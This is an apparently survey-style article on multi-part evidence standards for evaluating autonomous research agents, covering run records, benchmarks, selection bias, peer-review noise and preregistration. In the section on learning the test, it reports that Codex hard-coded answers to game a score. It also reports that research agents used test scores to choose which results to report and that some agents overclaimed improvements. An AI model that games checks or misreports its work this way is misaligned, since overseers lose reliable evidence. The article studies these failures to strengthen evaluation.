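# Multi-part evidence standards for evaluating open-ended autonomous research agents

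## What research agents produce and what an evidence standard asks

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports research over many steps with little or no human help. It usually consists of a large language model and a harness, the code that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and feeds each result back to it in a loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats this loop as the defining feature, so a model that answers once is not an agent until it runs in a loop with tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the system, rather than a person, select the next action in at least one stage of the research. Some agents now cover every stage, from choosing a question to revising the paper.

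An evidence standard lists the checks a research agent's finding must go through before anyone relies on it. It needs several parts because a finding can go wrong in several unrelated ways, and a benchmark score or a favourable review covers only a few of them.

### From question to paper

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) released the records of five consecutive runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running gpt-6.1-sol. The records make the agent's working cycle easy to follow. A person set the research area in a sentence or two (societal problems that open data can help to study) and gave no research advice after that.

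The agent begins by writing down the first three questions that come up and marking them as obvious. It then lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, looks for fields outside computer science where one of them would remove an obstacle, and writes at least twelve candidate questions. It revises or discards candidates with known defects, such as questions whose answers follow from the definitions or that lack public data for checking an AI's judgements. It searches for prior work on the best five, runs short feasibility trials on three of them, and sends all five to another model, gpt-6-astra, for a single critique. After choosing a question, it commits a plan to the record, runs its experiments on a laptop and writes the paper. It has 12 hours for all of this. A reviewer built on a rival company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, then reruns the computations,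 checks that the plans came before the results and writes a review, and the agent gets two more hours to revise.

All five runs ended in a finished paper. The reviewer recomputed the numbers in every first draft and still found problems in how the agent had interpreted them, and the agent then fixed those problems.

Besides the paper, each run left a run record, which is the log of what the agent wrote, executed and observed. For evaluation, this log should be complete, including failed attempts. In Fujimura's system, nobody may overwrite earlier entries. The record holds the plans, a timeline, every message from a person, every call to another model with its cost, and each claim with its evidence and a note on whether the claim is exploratory. It also holds a single command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without further use of AI.

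Earlier systems left more to people. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which goes through similar phases, generating ideas and checking their novelty, running experiments, writing up the results and reviewing them automatically. The team selected the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts to a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold, but the team judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Fujimura reported every run after freezing the system, so readers can at least count the failures.

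### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A task is verifiable if it has a measure that settles whether an attempt succeeded. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program *karpathy/autoresearch* is a clear example. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures its loss, which is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and reverts it otherwise. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. Mathematics has an even firmer check, since a proof assistant such as Lean confirms or rejects every step of a formal proof. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checks with this kind of guarantee and call a model that only grades an output a "judge".

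Explaining why the surviving edit works is an open-ended task because it has no fixed answer or agreed metric, and the agent must also decide what to test and what would count as success. It must think of rival explanations, find experiments that could distinguish between them, and notice when a line of work has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent cannot make decisions like these just by trying to raise or lower a number. They gave one agent six days and $3,000 of model use to work on one such problem, designing a detector that warns when the inputs to a prediction model for tabular data no longer resemble the data the model was meant for.

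The boundary is not sharp, because most open-ended projects contain verifiable pieces, such as code that has to run. The agents in that study handled those pieces well, completing all of the engineering, but they made little progress on the research questions.

### Artifact, claim and agent

By morning, the overnight loop in the earlier example has produced a new schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, and a write-up with the claim that the schedule lowers the loss because it steadies early training. An evaluator could be judging any of three things.

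The artifact is what the agent hands over, in this case the code, the trained model and the write-up. A claim is a statement the agent makes about the world or about a method, with a stated scope. The write-up contains two claims, one that the schedule lowers the loss and one that explains why it does, and the first can be true while the second is false. The agent's ability is whether it would do as well if run again on this problem or a similar one.

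Even within an artifact, the paper and the code can contradict each other. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from AstaBench, a suite of research tasks, that in 16% of the assessments a required step looked complete in the agent's paper but the code or other files contradicted it. A working artifact also doesn't settle whether the agent's claims are true. The instructions for agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) state that a strong score alone does not establish a scientific mechanism. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which scores agents from the records of their work, only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real. A single successful run can also give a badly mistaken impression of an agent's ability. Zhang and colleagues report that in ResearchGym, a benchmark built from real research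 code, the main agent beat the strongest baseline available to it in one run out of 15.

The three judgements differ in the table-data project from Kirgis and colleagues. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried six hand-designed statistics computed from the prediction model's internal signals. None gave an advantage, and the agent concluded that no useful internal signal existed.

The work held up as an artifact. The study describes a single script that regenerates all the results, and the team found no sign in the code or logs that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The paper's claim failed, however. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question and graded the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to none at all "a huge leap". One run settles very little about the agent's ability, but the study's other main project also ended in a clear rejection, and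 nearly all the same failures recurred when the team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. Five runs on two questions, including pilots, are still thin evidence, and newer models have appeared since, but the runs provide evidence about the agents that inspecting the script could not.

### Terms for the checks

Several checks involve redoing the work, and they differ in what the evaluator keeps the same. Reproduction means obtaining the reported result again from the agent's own code and data. Replication means testing the same claim with newly written code, new data or both. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms in nearly the same way, except that replication requires new data. The definition here also allows new code because, in computational research, a bug in the original code can still affect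 the results when the data change. Computer science papers may use the two terms the other way around, because the Association for Computing Machinery introduced definitions in 2013 that swap them, as explained in The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research.

Resampling and sensitivity analysis are also easy to confuse. Resampling repeats the work with fresh seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training or evaluation run), test items, implementations or agent runs to see how much the result varies. Sensitivity analysis repeats an analysis with other choices a competent researcher could defend, such as a different metric or a different rule for excluding bad data, to see whether the conclusion survives. A specification is one complete set of these choices. For example, running ten seeds under one specification is resampling. A sensitivity analysis might instead run ten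 specifications with one seed each, but it would be rather weak because chance could account for some of the differences.

*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises a programme in which 865 researchers tested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Reproduction succeeded at least approximately for 74% of 143 papers. When independent analysts made their own choices in analysing the same data, 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave the same result within a narrow tolerance. Replication with new data succeeded for 49% of 164 papers. Across the programme, the different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so passing one was a poor predictor of passing the others. These percentages describe human work published from 2009 to 2018 and may not apply to agents.

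A few more terms complete the set:

- Leakage is information reaching the agent or its method that would be unavailable in the situation the claim is about. Test answers among the training data are the usual example.
- A sealed test guards against some forms of leakage: its data and scores stay hidden from the agent until the agent has fixed its final output.
- Ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how the result changes.
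- A failure boundary is the set of conditions at which a claim stops being true.
- A critic is a person or AI system whose task is to refute a claim.
- A gate is a check that a finding has to pass, whatever its results elsewhere.

| Check | Question | A fault that can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage check | Did information reach the agent or its method that would be missing in real use? | A wrong conclusion from clean data |
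| Control without experiments | Would the agent have reached the same conclusion without running anything? | A badly designed experiment that did shape the conclusion |
| Reproduction | Do the agent's own code and data give the reported result again? | A bug that gives the same wrong number every time |
| Replication | Does the claim hold with new code, new data or both? | A false explanation of a real effect |
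| Resampling | How much does the result vary by chance? | A bias common to every repeat, such as a baseline that nobody tuned |
| Ablation | Which part of the method produces the gain? | A bug in code that all the versions share |
| Sensitivity analysis | Does the conclusion survive other defensible choices? | An error common to all specifications, such as wrong labels |
| Search for failure boundaries | Under which conditions does the claim stop being true? | A failure outside the range of the search |
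| Adversarial critique | Can a determined critic refute the claim? | A flaw the critic does not know to look for, or one absent from the files supplied |

Some checks can catch errors that others miss. For instance, an untuned baseline will pass reproduction and resampling, but a sensitivity analysis that gives the baseline the same tuning effort as the new method will expose it. Wrong labels may pass all three checks and show up only when someone replicates the work on new data.

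### Who needs a verdict

A researcher who wants to build on a result mostly needs to know whether the claim is correct. If the agent succeeds only once in fifteen attempts, that matters little to the researcher as long as the success is real. A journal has to judge the claim and the artifact together because its readers will use both.

A laboratory asking whether agents can automate research is evaluating the agent, and one excellent paper is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Laboratories are already making such judgements. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a publication on AI engineering, reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considered it the automated research intern he had wanted. Kirgis and colleagues add that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume agents will soon do AI research themselves, so people outside the laboratories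 also have a stake in the answer.

All of them face a shortage of checking time. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of ordinary coding agents to work on optimization theory and physical science. Within weeks they had notes, drafts and proofs that they expected would take at least several months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those whose work AI had sped up spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. They argue that publishing assumes authors have checked their own work, and that this assumption fails once a researcher can produce more than one person can read. An evidence standard that only a large team could carry out would therefore help few of the people who need it.

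### How existing evaluations divide

Many evaluations score agents on a fixed metric. In MLE-bench, for example, agents enter 75 past machine-learning competitions, and a program grades their predictions against hidden answers. Tests like this are objective and easy to repeat, but a reader can learn little from a good prediction file about why a method works.

Others test whether the agent can recover a known finding. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a question from a published paper, such as how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in a long input. The known answer is that accuracy follows a U-shape, highest when the passage is at the start or the end. A model splits the agent's conclusion into single claims and compares them with the published ones. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with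 the share of published claims it recovered, and the best agent scored below 50 out of 100. Those agents ran on models of the gpt-5 generation, so the figure is already old. A more lasting limitation is that the design gives no credit for a true finding that the original paper did not make.

*TruthInsightBench* (2026) uses no answer key for that reason. Its 40 tasks, from ten sciences, give the agent data and a neutral goal, and a model scores how well the evidence supports whatever claims the agent makes. Four coding agents on the same base model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They earned about 35 of the 45 points for evidence that others can audit, about 2 of 15 for testing controls, and almost none of the 10 for showing that a result holds across datasets. This pattern deserves more weight than the exact totals, because the agents shared one base model and the judge was also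 a model.

The rest rely on people or models reading the paper, as with The AI Scientist's workshop submissions, or on expert grading. In shadow evaluations, for example, researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question behind their own unpublished paper.

Zhang and colleagues sort representative evaluations into five levels by the strength of the claim each can support. Most are at the second level, correctness on a defined task. The fifth, a scientific contribution, appears only as a direction for future work. Outsiders often lack the materials to support stronger claims. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a particular run.

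## Why one score is not enough

An agent that tries many things and keeps whichever scores best will report progress even if it has made none. This happens even when no one makes a mistake, and the size of the error is easy to calculate.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

In Karpathy's training loop, an agent can test 40 changes in under three and a half hours. Even if all 40 are useless, their scores will differ a little because chance affects every training run, and the agent will keep the change with the best score.

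Let μ be the true score that all n versions share, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in one measurement. The measured score of version i is then μ + σZᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner is the version with the largest Zᵢ, so on average

expected best score = μ + σcₙ,

where cₙ is the average value of the largest of n draws. To find cₙ, let Φ(z) be the chance that one draw falls below z. All n draws fall below z with probability Φ(z)ⁿ. The derivative of this expression, nφ(z)Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ is the normal density, is the density of the largest draw, and averaging z over it gives cₙ.

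| Equally good versions tried (n) | cₙ | Apparent gain with noise of 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.9 |

With noise of 0.6 points, the best of 40 useless versions will appear to gain 0.6 × 2.16, or about 1.3 points. If the agent also measures the unchanged method once, the best version will beat it with probability 40/41, because each of the 41 measurements is equally likely to be the highest. Trying fewer versions helps only a little, since the false gain from 10 versions is still 0.9 points. Measuring each version four times and averaging works better, because it halves the noise and therefore the false gain. The noise here includes only variation that differs between versions. An easy set of test questions raises every score alike and doesn't affect which version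 wins.

Usually some changes help and others do harm. Hu and Tang (2026) extend the calculation to this case in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of s, then on average only s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's measured lead over the average version is real. When s and σ are both 0.6 points, the best of 40 versions has a measured lead of about 1.8 points over the average version, and half of that lead is luck.

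Hu and Tang also measured the effect in Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, the loop scored four rewrites on a small set of items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. When the loop reused the same 16 items in every round, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 items held back from the loop. With 256 items, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. In another test, which started from an instruction that already worked well, the loop measured gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification tasks using 16 items, while accuracy on the held-back items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

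The formula assumes fresh items for every decision, so it does not describe loops that reuse items over many rounds. The study also used fairly small models, which edited only instructions, not research code. Still, every agent that keeps changes based on a finite test makes the same kind of decision. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the bias on average, although a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points.

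### Choosing what to report

A score also depends on the dataset, which agents often choose themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose datasets. They invented a task that no model could have been trained on, in which the agent has to build a classifier that predicts whether a hidden rule will accept or reject a sequence of coloured shapes. They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names, shuffled them for every run and asked the agent to pick four. The instructions listed the best previous accuracy for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones.

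The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets. It named its datasets in 350 of the 1,000 research plans it wrote, and 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When Luo and colleagues removed the previous accuracies from the instructions, that share fell to 18.0%, close to what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, but it took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. This habit lets the order of a list influence the result, even though it isn't self-serving. Order also mattered when Luo and colleagues offered Agent Laboratory two equally valid metrics. It reported only one of them in all 20 runs that listed that metric first, and both in 17 of the 20 runs that listed it second. Neither system seemed to pick the metric that made its results look better.

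A more serious fault appeared when the systems chose which experiment to report. For each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They had the system select the best one, ten times per project. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and repeated the 200 trials. A sound procedure would select the same experiments both times, because test scores should not be used until the choice is final.

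| System | Selected the experiment with the best training and validation results: original / reversed test scores | Selected the one with the worst: original / reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% / 43.5% | 1.0% / 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% / 31.5% | 0.0% / 49.0% |

Both systems used test scores to select among their attempts, so the calculation for the best of n attempts applies to the scores they report. The more experiments they run, the more luck contributes to those scores. A separate check found that neither system had trained on the test data, so an evaluator who looked only for that kind of leakage would have missed the problem.

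These percentages provide little information about current agents. But the error came from a design decision, not a weak model, because the component that chose among the experiments received their test results. A newer system with the same design could repeat it.

Developers can be just as selective with whole papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents' papers cost little to generate, so a developer can submit many to peer review, announce the accepted ones and never disclose the rest.

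### Learning the test instead of the task

An agent can also optimize the score directly. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used a loop like Karpathy's to build part of an app that checks people's memorization of the Quran. Given a speech-recognition transcript, the program had to identify the recited verses, divide the transcript between them and reject recordings that contained no recitation. The score was the sum of the errors on these tasks, so lower was better, and a program that rejected everything scored 2.0. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, had three attempts each, with a limit of 30 experiments or one hour.

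Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, which made Codex's score about ten times better. All six programs used much the same algorithm, and after 13 experiments, about where Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead. Codex gained much of the rest of its lead by writing answers into its code. Each of its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse identifiers, and one had an entry that matched a single garbled transcript to the correct verse. Claude Code's programs contained none, and it refused to add special cases for single recordings. The set-up made memorization easy. The loop scored the programs on the same recordings the agents worked with, its error reports printed the correct verses, and the instructions didn't forbid using them.

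The team then reran the comparison after holding back 107 of the 258 recordings, telling both agents about this, removing the correct answers from the error reports and isolating the runs from each other. The memorized verses disappeared. On the held-back recordings, Codex's errors in finding and dividing verses averaged 0.085, against 0.121 for Claude Code, so Codex, which had memorized answers earlier, also wrote the programs that transferred better. Codex still had the worse full score, 0.251 against 0.121, because one of its programs accepted a recording that contained no recitation. The held-back set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the program's score.

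Three runs per agent on one task are too few to judge either product, and because the team made all four changes at once, nobody can tell which of them stopped the memorization. But the comparison depended heavily on the choice of score. Codex was ten times better on the visible recordings, worse on the held-back ones, and moderately better on the held-back ones when the team excluded rejection errors.

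### What the agent did to get the score

Two runs can reach the same score in very different ways. An agent whose score doesn't improve for hours may be ruling out explanations one by one, or it may be making changes at random. *Open-Endedness Bench* ignores the final score and uses the run record to grade the work.

It turns the record into a graph whose nodes are either actions the agent took, such as running a test or editing a file, or statements it made, such as beliefs or predictions. A language model identifies the actions and statements and must quote the record for each one. A program discards any item whose quotation does not appear word for word in the record. The model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a certain test bears on a certain prediction, three times each, and the program uses the majority answers to connect statements to actions. Every statement starts out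 as untested, and only a result returned by an executed action can mark it as supported or contradicted, so an agent gets no credit for writing that it checked something.

Most of the scores measure the share of opportunities that the agent took or missed. For example, one measures the share of launched experiments with a result that the agent read, judged and did not later withdraw. Another measures the share of contradicted ideas that the agent later repaired or explained.

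The benchmark's best-known result, that only 16–29% of claimed improvements were real, excludes 91 of its 119 runs. In those 91 runs, agents trained language models further, and the researchers could not check the agents' claims against the true result of each experiment. They could do so for the other two sources, which were the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model faster, with 310 logged experiments, and a set of chip-design tasks with 150. Of the experiments that agents read as improvements, 16% in the speedrun and 29% in chip design had actually beaten the best result so far in that run.

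The agents' judgements in the speedrun carried some information, since only 1% of the experiments they judged to be no improvement had beaten the best result. In chip design, their judgements were nearly worthless. Experiments on which the agent gave no verdict succeeded 31% of the time, slightly more often than those it called improvements. Noise explains much of the agents' error in the speedrun, because running the same configuration again changed the loss by more than most of their changes did. Of the 324 follow-up experiments in the speedrun, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real, which a reader cannot discover from the final training speed alone.

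Grading the process has weaknesses too, because it can cover only what the agent writes down. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for its experiments on a scale from 0 to 1, while four of the other five models scored 0.42 or more. The researchers note that a model scores low here if its record omits its reasoning, so the gap may have little to do with the quality of its experiments. The benchmark did flag 10 of the 11 runs that independent auditors had found to be cheating, and scoring a record a second time changed a score by a median of only 0.04.

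### Grades from reviewers

Expert reviewers can grade research that has no metric. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much such grades depend on who reviews the paper. Both times, the organizers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees.

In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, according to the figures in Cortes and Lawrence (2021), *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23.0%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

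These rates look fairly low because both committees rejected most papers. In 2021 they accepted 22.7% on average, and two committees accepting that share at random would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.59. The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

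Some of this disagreement concerns papers that could reasonably have been either accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted borderline decisions as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share. They also found that scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, and concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

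Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the two experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind. Using public review scores, Huang estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, a similar conference, between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend over time.

Noise in reviews makes selective reporting more effective. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If a developer submitted ten papers drawn at random from such rejects, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 80% (1 − 0.851¹⁰). If the developer then announced only that acceptance, readers would learn almost nothing about how good the system is.

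AI reviewers do not solve this problem. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models agreed with each other more often than the NeurIPS committees had, especially when the models came from the same family. But consistent decisions can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references. AI reviewers also do not always agree closely. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.48 between the scores of three AI reviewers at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI.

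Authors can also consult an AI reviewer as often as they like before submitting. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had a language model revise 984 papers over ten rounds in response to its own reviews. This could raise the overall score for 36% of them. The edits may work less well on a reviewer other than the model that made them.

### When one score is enough

Automatic scoring is easier to scale than expert grading. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review takes an expert days. An evaluator who wants to compare twenty agents on a hundred tasks will almost certainly need an automatic score.

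Comparisons between scores also tend to be more stable than the scores themselves. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites work in which researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests with new data. The models' accuracies shifted, but their relative progress stayed largely the same. It also cites an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on the machine-learning site Kaggle, which found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards. Comparing models cancels out any shift that affects them all equally. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) adds that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. Agents built on different language models do not meet this condition.

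For some decisions, a score on fresh data is enough. A developer who wants working software may not care why it works. In the Quran study, the best program scored 0.079 on the held-back recordings (lower is better), against 0.760 for the app's previous hand-built program, and the team put the new one into production. Most of that gap comes from a single recording without recitation that the old program failed to reject. Even without that recording, the new program made less than a third of the old one's errors in finding and dividing verses. The team used the same recordings to choose the winner, so the score probably overstates its performance a little, but the decision to switch looks sound.

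The clearest case is a computer-checked proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for any person to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians can still trust the result because a small piece of code called the kernel does all the verification. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, two organizations that support Lean and its mathematical library had run several independent checkers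 and certified the proof.

Selection does no harm here because the verdict of a correctly working checker contains no noise. σ is therefore zero, and so is σcₙ, however many attempts the agent makes. A proof that passes after a million failed attempts is as strong as one that passes on the first attempt.

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, so someone still has to check that the statement is the right one. That is why the two organizations certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as well as its proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in Lean, uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not capture the intended one. Informal texts often leave out trivial exceptions that a formal statement must spell out. For instance, attempts to formalize a problem by the mathematician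 Paul Erdős, number 978 in an online collection, showed that the original question needed several extra conditions.

Sometimes the original wording is too vague to settle the matter. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved one version of another Erdős problem, though it was unclear at first whether Erdős had meant that version. AI systems can also overlook errors in their own formal statements. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds of the AI's own checks until a person constructed counterexamples. The team recommends that a person review every statement before the AI tries to prove it.

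## Fix the claim and the rules before the run

Most empirical claims, unlike theorems in Lean, have no exact statement. An agent that reports its method "improves training" can choose what that means after seeing the results, and it will usually find a meaning that fits them. An evaluator can prevent this by writing down the claim and the rules for judging it before the test begins.

### From a loose claim to a testable one

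The overnight loop in the earlier example claimed that a new learning-rate schedule lowers the loss. One lucky run could seem to confirm this, and one unlucky run could seem to refute it. A testable version, with numbers invented for illustration, would be:

> In five-minute training runs of this model on this dataset and graphics card, the new schedule lowers the average loss on sealed text by at least 0.9% compared with the old schedule, after 40 tuning runs for each.

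The population is all the runs that different seeds could produce, so no single run can settle the claim. The comparator is the old schedule with the same amount of tuning, and the metric is the average loss on sealed text. The smallest useful effect is a 0.9% reduction in loss, the least that would justify switching. Without this minimum, an agent with enough computing time could prove that a schedule lowers the loss by 0.01%, which would help nobody. The scope is this model, dataset, hardware and training time, so the claim does not extend to larger models.

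Changing a claim's scope can reverse the verdict on it. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) discusses a claim that a measure called LCA distance is a better predictor than ordinary accuracy of how well image classifiers handle unfamiliar images. The claim covers four datasets, and the comparison holds on all of them. On a fifth dataset, which the claim explicitly excludes, ordinary accuracy is the far better predictor, with a correlation of 0.980 against 0.582 for LCA distance. A test on all five would wrongly reject the claim.

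He et al. built a tool that turns written claims into executable tests by fixing the quantities to compare, the cases, the scope and the numerical rule. They could tie only 54 of 243 claims from existing research records to evidence this way. The tests settled 40 of the 54, of which 32 held and eight did not. Two of the eight exposed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. Most of the other claims need a different kind of check, so the low coverage doesn't mean they were empty.

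The choice of metric matters just as much. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to measure how well a model predicts the spread of social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts is close to 100% accurate, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both can publish the first result and discard the second.

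### What to fix and what to record

The evaluator should also settle every choice that could change the verdict. For the schedule, the plan might contain these entries:

| Choice | Entry in the plan | What the agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data splits | Separate texts for training, for choosing between schedules and for the sealed test | Move difficult texts out of the test |
| Baseline | The old schedule, with 40 tuning runs | Compare a tuned method with an untuned one |
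| Seeds | 24 new seeds, each used once with each schedule | Drop the unlucky seeds |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 24 pairs of runs, whatever the early results | Stop when the average happens to look good |
| Failures | One retry after a hardware fault; any other failure counts as zero reduction | Leave crashes out of the average |
| Pass threshold | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the reduction must be at least 0.9% | Lower the bar after seeing the result |

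The threshold follows the same logic as the Discovery Certification Protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which requires a smallest useful gain to be registered before the agent starts. If language models take part in the experiment, the plan also needs their exact versions, the full prompts and the rules for handling unusable answers.

A pass rule must state the direction of the effect. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake made while using Brain Researcher, their system for analysing brain scans with AI agents. The hypothesis was that one type of brain connection differs more than another between people with and without schizophrenia. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over and counted every statistically significant difference as support, even those in the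 wrong direction. Almost all the comparisons therefore appeared to support the hypothesis. The automated review missed the error, but a person found it by reading the code. When scored correctly, 12 of the 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis.

During the test, the run record should also link every attempt to a planned job, and note the software versions and each departure from the plan, however small, with its time and reason. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when agents stop searching, had a rule for withdrawing one of its main claims if a hypothesis failed for two of three models. The study never had to use the rule, but it does report as a deviation that the researchers saved a setting in a results file instead of the plan.

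### Showing that the plan came first

Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows why preregistration matters when experiments are cheap to run. In a simulation with 2,430 versions of one experiment, an irrelevant number appeared to pull language models' estimates strongly towards it in some versions, push them away in others, and have no effect in the rest. An agent that tried every version could choose which of these conclusions to report.

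A plan kept on the agent's own computer is weak evidence that the analysis was fixed before the run. The analysis plan of *Scientific Agents* (2026) has a file timestamp about 35 minutes before the first main run, but the researchers first saved it to version control the next morning. The only evidence of its timing is therefore that timestamp and their own log. A public registry or an outside time-stamping service would establish the timing with almost no effort.

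Even a genuine timestamp does not show what happened before it. Someone can run an experiment many times, register the version that worked and then run it once more. Vaccaro's template therefore requires a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried. People can lie about this history, but an evaluator can check an agent's account against a complete run record.

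Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter rule for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. The researcher registers the whole procedure and then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the procedure to that model. They tested the rule on two tasks with no real effect to find: spotting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and judging which of two days' food had fewer calories. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for reviews and 32 of 44 for food. In their preregistered test, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

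Much of the food result may be due to chance. A set-up counted as producing a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, and random guessing would reach that 31% of the time. About 69% of set-ups that passed by chance would therefore fail any fresh test, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues found. The rule still requires a fresh test, and the typical wait for a new model was only about ten days. For research that doesn't use a language model for measurement, a sealed test serves the same purpose.

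### Plans that agents write

Agents can draft these plans themselves. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one of 39 published claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams have already tested on new data. The agent must write a preregistration before running its analysis, and a language model compares 30 entries in it with the human team's plan. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), writing the plan first mirrors the standards of rigorous human research, and the evaluation covers whether agents keep to their plans.

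| Model | Score for the plan (out of 100) | Agreement with the human team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.8 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.4 | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 61.5% |
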